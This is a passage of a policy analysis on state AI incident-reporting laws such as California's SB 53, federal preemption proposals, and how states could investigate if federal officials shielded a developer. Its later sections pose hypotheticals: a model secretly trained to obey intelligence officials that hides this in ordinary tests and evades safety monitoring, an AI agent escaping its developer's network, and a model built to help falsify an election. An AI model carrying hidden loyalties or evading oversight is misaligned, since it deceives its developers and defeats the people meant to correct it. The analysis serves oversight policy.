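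A federal floor might not save the part of SB 53 that requires incident reports to Cal OES. California gives developers fifteen days to report and usually counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. If Trahan keeps the 72-hour deadline and the wider definition from July, California's incident duty will be weaker than the federal one and could be preempted. The state's best argument would be that reporting to a second government is itself a form of protection, but Congress would need to say so in the text to settle the matter.

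California could avoid the problem by strengthening its own law first. The report Newsom released in November recommends a 48-hour deadline and a longer list of incidents, and a state law with both would be hard to call less protective. But if the Commerce Department decided which laws were protective enough, an aligned executive could still reject that law.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Recipient of incident reports | What would remain of SB 53's incident reports |
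|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill, November 2025 | AI laws in general | None announced | Duty on paper, without enforcement |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that "impose undue burdens" | None among the main elements | Probably nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Those on model development, for three years | CAISI | Little, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Commerce under secretary, then state attorneys general who opt in | Probably nothing |
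| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Those less protective than the federal act | Full text not released | Whatever is more protective than the federal duty |

### The case for one national rule

In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This is the tech industry's most prominent estimate. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster without state laws. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

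More than 90% of the figure therefore depends on how much state laws slow the use of AI across the economy. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of which do not concern frontier developers. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scheduling tool is unlikely to care whether its supplier sends incident reports to Cal OES. Even if the estimate is right for state AI laws as a whole, it provides almost no information about the effect of reporting duties.

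In 2024, federal officials estimated that quarterly reports would take each company 330 hours a year. If that time cost $300 an hour, each company would spend about $100,000 a year. Fifteen companies writing entirely separate reports for each of three states would spend about $4.5 million a year in total. Audits and safety frameworks would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the $60 billion a year that CCIA's estimate implies.

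CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a stronger argument about conflicting laws. At a panel on December 1, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also worried about small businesses, which can less easily afford to follow many sets of rules. Neither concern applies much to the three frontier laws, because they mostly use the same definitions and no small business trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, though both concerns are reasonable for AI laws in general.

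The case for federal expertise is harder to answer. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, only the federal government will have the resources and legal authority to deal with it. Agencies need years to build the necessary skills, so Congress should start now. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical regulations, and it could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license the people who audit them.

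He cites xAI as an example of what states cannot do. The company complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and generally, and California has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects Illinois's audits to get worse, because developers choose and pay their auditors and will tend to hire undemanding ones. A federal licensing office could revoke the license of an auditor that approved everything.

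The events of June 2026 support his argument. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Federal officials had to adapt a law written for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision. The FRONTIER Act would have required officials to make written findings and offer a hearing. The episode is also evidence that this administration does not always side with developers.

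Catastrophic risks also cross state lines. A pathogen released in Nevada would soon reach California, and a stolen model can be copied to any country within hours. A national law would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier reporting law and give their voters a say in the rules. It would still work even if California's governor sided with the state's largest AI companies. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose reporting bill the White House opposed, accepted much of this at the December panel. He wanted states to handle issues such as children's safety and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

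### The states' replies

In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They argued that a company could challenge nearly any state AI law by claiming that it affected how developers build models. For example, a child-safety law for chatbots might in practice require a company to retrain its chatbot.

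This is a good objection to the June draft, and Bullock made a similar one. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which lists the subjects it would bar states from regulating and exempts laws protecting minors. Signatories who cared mainly about chatbots or deepfakes might find the July bill acceptable.

Fiefia, who signed the letter, also objected to freezing state law for so long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the panel. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point, because it showed that SB 53's definition of an incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect. California can correct the definition in the next session, whereas Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, but only Congress could change the definition of an incident.

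Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct contradictions. States would have little reason to add rules, because the federal ones would already be good, but they could still do so if the federal government stopped enforcing its own.

The best reply to the argument from expertise is that federal officials and states can both receive the reports, since sending a second copy takes almost no effort. Expertise also helps only if the experts are free to use it. Bullock concedes that his case depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the under secretary answers to a skeptical secretary, the country's best specialists may be told not to act on an alarming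 report.

### How a federal ceiling worked in mortgage lending

A federal agency has previously replaced strict state rules with a weaker national one. In 1999, North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgage lending, meaning loans with abusive terms that borrowers often could not repay. Other states followed with their own limits on fees and penalties. In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ruled that such laws did not apply to national banks, which it supervises.

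The OCC's own rule barred national banks from lending mainly on a home's foreclosure value without considering whether the borrower could repay. The agency argued that banks operating across the country needed uniform rules. But the OCC relies largely on fees from the banks it supervises for funding, and a bank can switch to a state charter. That gave the agency a reason to keep banks satisfied, though it does not show that officials acted on it.

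Ding, Quercia, Reid and White tested the effect in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012). They treated the OCC's decision as a natural experiment because it freed national banks from state laws that still applied to many of their competitors. They compared how the two groups' mortgages performed before and after 2004, accounting for how strict each state's law was.

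Invented figures can illustrate the method. Suppose that in states with strong laws, the default rate rises by five percentage points on national banks' loans and by three points on loans from lenders still subject to state law. The three points probably reflect falling house prices and other changes that affected both groups. Ding and his colleagues would attribute the remaining two points to preemption, provided nothing else had affected the groups differently. They found that default risk did rise more for national banks' loans in states with strong laws after the OCC exempted the banks from those laws.

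That proviso is the study's main limitation. National banks may have changed which borrowers they sought, or sold new kinds of loans, for reasons unrelated to preemption. A default also does not prove that a loan was abusive, since borrowers can default after losing their jobs. Much of the riskiest lending came from companies the OCC did not supervise, so the agency's decision can explain only part of the foreclosure crisis.

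The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly reversed the override. The OCC can now displace a state consumer finance law mainly when the law prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers, and it must decide case by case. Companies owned by national banks lost their exemption from state law. For other financial firms, the act generally lets states protect consumers more strongly than federal law does. But it did not make federal law simply a minimum standard for national banks, and in 2024 the Supreme Court was still telling lower courts how to apply the interference test.

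The comparison with AI is imperfect because state lending laws told banks which loans they could make, while reporting laws only give officials information. Mortgage defaults are also common enough that researchers could measure the damage afterwards, which they couldn't do for catastrophes that may never happen. Still, the case shows how a uniform federal rule can leave people less protected when it is weaker than the state rules it displaces. Congress restored only part of the states' authority, six years later and after a financial crisis.

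### The November 2026 elections

Technology companies spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Butler (2025), who opposes preemption, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that AI companies had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political action committees in 2025, but he gave no breakdown. The best-known group, Leading the Future, favors a single national standard. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safety rules.

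The Democrats won both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll does not show how many of them were thinking of reporting laws or preemption, since a voter worried about electricity prices could have given the same answer.

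At least one Republican has won a primary after opposing the White House on AI. Four months after the administration attacked Fiefia's bill, he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. If it passes, Utah could become the first Republican-led state to receive reports under its own reporting law.

From January, Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing, so a broad moratorium has little chance of passing. They can also subpoena developers without going through a federal agency. That would give the public another way to learn of a danger if an aligned executive were hiding it. But a committee needs some idea of what to ask for, and if a company refused, the committee might have to spend months in court or rely on the Justice Department to prosecute.

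The new Democratic majorities cannot pass a law over the president's veto without many Republican votes. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill also usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to reach the president, four more than Democrats have.

Trump might well veto a strong reporting law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Its March framework also opposed a new federal rulemaking body. The FRONTIER Act would give an under secretary broad power to write rules, and Trahan's floor would deny the president the uniformity he wants. But the administration's restrictions on Fable 5 suggest it might accept some of the bill, especially the power to issue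 emergency orders.

A stalemate would favor the states. If Democrats will not pass a federal law that bars stricter state rules, and the president will not sign one that allows them, SB 53 stays in force and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January as planned. A stalemate would also leave the country without a federal reporting duty or a clear power to stop a dangerous model. The administration could also keep suing states and pressing agencies to write rules, since neither requires a new statute.

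Preemption could still pass as part of a bargain. Two Democrats besides Trahan supported the June draft, and some in the party may accept limits on state laws in return for strong federal rules. The elections also gave Democrats 30 governorships and the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those officials could press for new state laws, or opt in to federal reports if Congress ever allows it, but winning these offices did not give them a frontier reporting duty to enforce.

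### The 2026 defense bill

The outgoing Republican majorities keep control until January, and the annual defense bill gives them one more chance to pass preemption. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the final bill.

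The AI provisions Lau and colleagues describe in those negotiations would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties support adding them. MeriTalk's list of technology provisions in the House version does not include preemption either, though negotiators could add it before the final vote.

The House version includes a reporting program for AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department. The department would track and fix problems arising from the AI systems it develops, buys or uses. This could help engineers and commanders spot a faulty model. But if the department and a developer both wanted to conceal an incident, the report would go to the people concealing it.

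Obernolte hoped to use a different route. In September, he said that the FRONTIER Act might get a hearing in November and that leaders could combine it with the rest of his package for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Two months later, Trahan was rewriting the bill without his agreement. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

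## What states could do now if the White House sided with a developer

Congress may take months to decide whether states can keep their reporting laws. Until then, a state that suspected federal officials of helping a developer hide something would have to rely on the powers it already has. The likelihood that a state will need those powers depends partly on how the administration has dealt with developers in 2026.

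### The White House and the developers in 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report the results to a board committee. None of these commitments involves reporting to a government. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

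The accord is good evidence that Trump prefers self-regulation, but weaker evidence that the companies do, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for government rules.

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump presented it as a sequel to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises. The task force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. STL.News's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says it will examine the existing ways of reporting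 AI hacks and other incidents, so its recommendations could lead to a federal reporting standard.

Federal agencies have also acted against developers. In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency reportedly planned to question top executives. The FTC would have little reason to collect such documents if it wanted to protect the companies. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, can press the investigation or let it lapse, and he also works closely with the president's staff as a member of the White House task force.

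The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence against a general alliance. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let it keep Claude out of military contracts.

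Two courts have reached different conclusions about why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found no link to the company's advocacy and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Anthropic is contesting that ruling.

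On either account, the administration was willing to punish a developer eight months after giving it a large contract. A federal contract is therefore weak evidence that an agency and a developer will protect each other. The appeals court did not require hostile intent, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in their way. A developer that receives an improper federal request now knows that it might be punished for refusing.

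Trump has also intervened on behalf of one company's chief executive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned on November 12 during a scandal. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance lobbied its directors. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about one of the company's customers. The Democrats may find nothing improper, and neither matter involves a report on a model's dangers.

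This evidence shows alignment only in the mildest sense. The White House and much of the industry prefer light regulation, though some developers want more rules than the president does. The Nvidia case makes it plausible that officials and a company could protect each other for political or commercial reasons, but no public evidence shows them hiding a dangerous test result or jointly abusing power. The law still needs to cover such cases.

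### Would a secretly loyal model be reportable?

Suppose officials in a federal intelligence agency ask a large frontier developer to train a model that secretly puts their instructions ahead of everyone else's. The chief executive agrees and assigns a few engineers. The company uses the model in-house to write code, secure its network and help train later models. The officials call this a classified program to keep AI under reliable national command, and a government lawyer advises them that it is lawful. Nobody has been hurt. It is early 2027, so the reporting duties of California, New York and Illinois all apply.

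The developer probably has no incident to report in any of the three states. The only incident that could qualify is the model deceiving its developer, and the chief executive knows about the model's loyalty. But the safety team does not, so a state could argue that the "developer" is the whole company and that the model is deceiving it by defeating the team's monitoring.

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its senior executives know, with an exception for executives who act against the company's interests. Even if a state persuaded a court to apply the exception, it would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

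A quarterly summary on internal use is somewhat more likely to contain a clue. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If the safety team tested for this, noticed something odd and assessed it as a catastrophic risk, the company would have to summarize the assessment for Cal OES. New York and Illinois require similar summaries. The chief executive could prevent such an assessment by keeping the model away from the safety team.

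The developer might also break California's rule against materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about whether it follows its own framework. If the company says it tests every internal model for hidden behavior but has exempted this one, the statement is false even if the federal program is lawful. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a chief executive who had ordered the exemption would have trouble using that defense.

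The officials could respond by putting secrecy terms in a contract, since California's act yields to a federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. They could also classify the project, and they would have a stronger claim to classify it than to classify a developer's private test results, because the company built the loyalty for the government. But neither step would require the company to tell the public that it had tested a model when it had not.

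### Would the developer report it?

The developer would almost certainly not file a report. Reporting would expose its chief executive, while the maximum fine under SB 53 for not reporting is $1 million, and the state could impose it only after discovering the violation. A company that worried about fines could also ask the officials for legal cover.

The Defense Production Act could protect the developer from state fines. The act lets the president require a company to put defense contracts ahead of its other work. It also protects the company from damages and penalties for anything that results from obeying such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. White House officials could therefore turn a private request to the developer into a formal order, and the developer could cite that order if a state tried to fine it.

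This protection has limits. The power to decide which contracts come first does not clearly include the power to decide whom a model should obey. An order to build the model would not necessarily protect the company from liability for misleading the public about it. Officials who wanted to hide their role also might not want to sign an order.

### Could an employee tell the state?

Since the developer would say nothing, the state would probably depend on an employee to come forward. The special whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover safety staff, but the chief executive is hiding the loyalty from them. The engineers who built it, and everyone in New York, may have only the protection of general whistleblower laws.

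A developer's safety employee in California who did find out would be protected by the state's whistleblower chapter, which FindLaw reproduces. The chapter covers a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, so she would not have to show that training this one took more than 10^26 operations. If the company retaliated, she could ask a court for a temporary order and would need to show reasonable cause. The court would have to consider whether the retaliation might deter her colleagues from speaking up, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

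She could also use the company's anonymous internal channel. Large developers must share complaints made through it with their officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused. Directors who didn't know about the arrangement might learn of it this way, and they could stop it faster than any state could.

The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 5 percent chance of telling a state official. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent with ten people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 14 percent with three. Better legal protection that doubled each person's chance of telling would raise these figures to 65 and 27 percent. The real figures would probably be lower, because the chief executive would pick people he trusted. The example still suggests that protecting the engineers would do more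 good than shortening the deadline for a report the company will never file.

The federal government could deter employees from reporting to states by giving them security clearances. An engineer who then told a state attorney general classified details could face federal prosecution, and no state law could protect her. She would be safer going to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, which Democrats will chair from January 2027. She could also tell the state only that the company's public statement about its testing was false. That might be enough to start an investigation, but she would need a lawyer to judge whether even that was classified.

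### Could the state understand what it was told?

The model would behave normally in ordinary tests because the engineers designed it to. To find the loyalty, investigators might need the model's weights, its training data, and specialists in hidden behavior. Neither Cal OES nor the Illinois emergency agency exists to do this work. New York's office can charge developers for its costs and might hire experts sooner. The federal government employs some of the best specialists, but the officials behind the project could tell them not to help.

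The company's messages would be much easier to understand. A state prosecutor needs no technical training to recognize an email in which an official asks for a model that will secretly obey him. Records showing that the company skipped the usual safety tests for one internal model would also be revealing. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might notice the missing tests while checking whether the company had followed its framework, and could report the omission without discovering the model's secret loyalty.

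If the federal government classified the relevant material, the state might be unable to use outside experts, since a university researcher without clearance could not lawfully examine it. The best chance would be to find enough evidence in ordinary business records, such as the safety team's schedules, before federal officials knew what the state was looking for.

### What happened when states investigated the NSA

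An attorney general who believed the employee could begin with a subpoena, as California's did with OpenAI in September 2026. He could ask for whatever the company redacted from documents it must publish, because SB 53 requires it to keep that information for five years. The federal government would probably sue to stop him, as it sued five states twenty years ago when they tried to find out whether telephone companies had secretly given customers' records to the National Security Agency (NSA).

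In 2006, New Jersey's attorney general, Zulima Farber, subpoenaed ten telephone carriers under the state's consumer-protection law. Officials in Vermont, Connecticut and Missouri sought similar information. Maine's utilities commission asked for much less, only a sworn statement that Verizon had told the truth when it denied giving the NSA its customers' call records. The federal government sued officials in all five states.

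Vaughn Walker, the chief federal judge in San Francisco, heard the cases together. In his first ruling, *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (Walker, 2007), he rejected the government's claims that the state inquiries violated the Supremacy Clause and intruded on its power over foreign affairs. He put off deciding its third argument, that the inquiries would expose state secrets. But he also held that the government could sue without a statute authorizing it, because the inquiries affected national security. An administration today could use the same reasoning to sue a state.

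In July 2008, Congress passed a law that barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged help to an intelligence agency, demanding information about it, or penalizing the provider for it. Lawyers for the states had expressed "grave concerns" in a letter, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, that asked a congressional committee to remove this provision.

Walker ended all five inquiries in a second ruling, *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Vermont had tried to save its investigation by limiting it to the companies' general privacy practices. Walker refused to separate the harmless questions from the others because every inquiry had begun as an attempt to learn about the NSA. The states did not appeal, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

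For two years, then, the states could lawfully question the companies, but they learned little. AT&T refused to answer Vermont for months, and Verizon left any cooperation with the NSA out of its answers. The companies were more open with Congress, acknowledging that they gave customer information to law enforcement in many circumstances. Yet the same Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, took away the states' power to investigate, and a Republican president signed the bill. A Democratic Congress in 2027 might not protect state investigators either if the administration persuaded it that national security was at stake.

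### Does the 2008 law cover AI developers?

The 2008 provision is still in the federal code and might already apply to the secretly loyal model. It defines assistance as information, facilities "or another form of assistance", according to GovInfo's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, so building a model for an intelligence agency could qualify. PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense* summarizes the definition of a provider as including companies with access to equipment that handles communications. A developer that stores and processes millions of customers' conversations arguably meets that definition, although Congress was thinking of telephone and internet companies in 2008.

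If the provision applies, it could block a state reporting duty as well as a subpoena, since it forbids states to require disclosure "through regulation or any other means". An employee's tip could weaken the state's position, because an inquiry that began with an allegation about an intelligence agency would look much like those that Walker stopped. An inquiry that began with a consumer's complaint about false advertising might not, and the 2009 ruling expressly left states free to ask the same questions in a new inquiry with a different origin.

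The provision covers only help to intelligence agencies, so a request from the White House staff or the Commerce Department would fall outside it unless an intelligence agency was also involved. A state could also challenge the provision's constitutionality with better arguments than the five states had. Walker reasoned that the provision did not commandeer state officials because it only prohibited them from acting, but the Supreme Court rejected the distinction between prohibiting and requiring action in *Murphy* in 2018. A court might still uphold the provision because it gives companies a federal right to help intelligence agencies without answering to states.

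### Suits, hearings and warnings to other officials

A state with enough evidence could sue the developer. In California, the attorney general would probably rely on SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law. The developer would answer that it had been working for the federal government.

The constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or treating its contractors worse than other companies. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim workers' compensation, because the law imposed costs on the federal government that other employers in the state did not bear. The AI reporting laws avoid this problem because they apply to frontier developers regardless of who their customers are.

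The doctrine also leaves states some room to demand information from federal suppliers. In 1990, the Court upheld a North Dakota rule that required liquor suppliers to report their shipments to military bases. Walker's 2007 ruling likewise rejected the government's immunity argument against the telephone inquiries. An injunction ordering the developer to switch off the model would be harder to defend, because if a federal agency depended on the model, the state would come close to deciding how that agency did its work. A court would be more likely to let the state penalize false statements to the public.

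The federal government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim, usually deferring heavily to the government. If the case cannot proceed without the secret, the judge may dismiss it. The privilege can apply even after information has leaked to journalists. In 2022, the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors that could have confirmed the location of a secret prison, even though news reports had named the country.

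But the privilege applies to evidence in lawsuits. It does not prevent a governor from speaking publicly about unclassified facts or a legislature from calling witnesses.

A state legislature could question the developer's chief executive under oath at a public hearing. Federal officials could decline to attend, because states generally cannot compel them to testify. State legislators would also have to be careful with classified material, because the Constitution does not protect them from federal charges for what they say in debate, as it does members of Congress. That protection let Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971.

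Telling Congress may therefore be the state's most useful step. California's act allows officials to send incident reports and reports from covered employees to the federal government, which includes Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, a new bipartisan AI caucus in the House plans to find out what caused serious AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response. State officials could also approach the committees that Democrats will lead, some of whose staff have security clearances. Warning other states is legally simplest for New York because its law permits sharing reports with other governments. However, any governor can call another about facts that no law makes confidential.

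The administration might respond by withholding money. Cal OES depends partly on federal emergency grants, and a threat to delay them before the fire season would be serious. A state could sue, because Congress must make grant conditions clear and, under a 2012 Supreme Court ruling, may not use very large sums to coerce states. Even if the state won, it might go months without the money. New York's office is less exposed because developers fund it.

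### If the request is plainly illegal

Suppose instead that the officials want the model to help them falsify an election and say so in writing. The exclusion for lawful federal activity no longer helps the developer. The 2009 classification rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. A federal official cannot claim immunity from state prosecution for acts that federal law did not authorize. A presidential pardon covers only federal crimes, so the president could not protect the conspirators from state charges.

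Despite these advantages, the state would be no more likely to learn of the plan. Everyone involved would have more reason to keep quiet, and the plan might still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Secrecy can also protect illegal conduct for a time. In 2007, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Khaled El-Masri, who said the CIA had abducted and mistreated him. The court relied on the state secrets privilege and did not decide whether his account was true.

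### If the developer acts alone

If the developer's chief executive gave the model a secret loyalty to himself and federal officials showed no interest, he would have no federal contract or order to cite as a defense. The officials would have no program to classify, the 2008 law would not apply, and the government would have little reason to claim that state secrets were at stake. A state attorney general could issue subpoenas and sue much as Bonta did after the attack on Hugging Face.

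The company would still be unlikely to report its own leader. But if a single engineer planted the loyalty without the leaders' knowledge, the model would clearly be deceiving its developer, and the company would have to report the deception if it materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would be a victim as well as a suspect, and it might also want the state's help in finding out how far the loyalty had spread. A reporting duty could then bring the state valuable information even about a deliberate attempt to gain power.

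### If Washington plays down an accident

State reporting helps most with an ordinary accident that federal officials would rather not discuss. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's network and disrupts a hospital's computers, and the delay in treatment injures a patient. Even if federal officials call this a minor software fault, all three states classify it as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the developer must report it to each of them.

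The developer has good reasons to comply. The hospital already knows something went wrong, and a company that hid its role would risk a worse scandal later. State officials could compare the company's account with the federal government's and ask the hospital for its records. They could also warn other hospitals, which is a normal part of an emergency agency's job and requires no expertise in hidden loyalties. The federal government would have few legal grounds to stop them, since the accident involved no secret program or federal operation.

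But if the hospital's staff restored the computers before anyone was hurt, the developer might not have to report the accident, as with the attack on Hugging Face. For accidents like this, widening the definition of an incident would help more than any new power over the federal government.

### Are state officials independent of developers?

State officials who resist federal pressure can still give in to a developer. California is home to most of the largest frontier developers and depends heavily on income tax from its highest earners, many of whom hold technology shares. A governor facing a budget deficit has a reason to keep those people and companies in the state. Illinois has less to lose because few of the developers' employees and owners live there.

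People connected to developers can also spend heavily on state politics. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million by early October 2026 to fight a proposed California tax on billionaires, according to a headline in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The tax could cost him $13 billion and isn't an AI safety law, but candidates for state office can see how much one founder can spend on an issue he cares about. National groups such as Leading the Future can also support candidates in several states at once, which is another way that several state offices could fail for the same reason.

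Despite these incentives, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget, and Bonta filed his own suit a month later. A governor who values a developer's taxes cannot simply order the attorney general to drop a case, because voters in all three states elect the two separately. But these suits followed public scandals, when an attorney general could gain votes by acting. Acting on a confidential report would win no such votes, and an official could ignore the report without voters knowing.

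SB 53 gives legislators a limited way to notice if the state fails to act on reports. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature an annual summary of the whistleblower reports he has reviewed, and Cal OES must do the same for incident reports. If the summaries show many reports and the state has taken no visible action, legislators will have a reason to ask why. The summaries will not identify the companies involved or include reports that an office failed to review.
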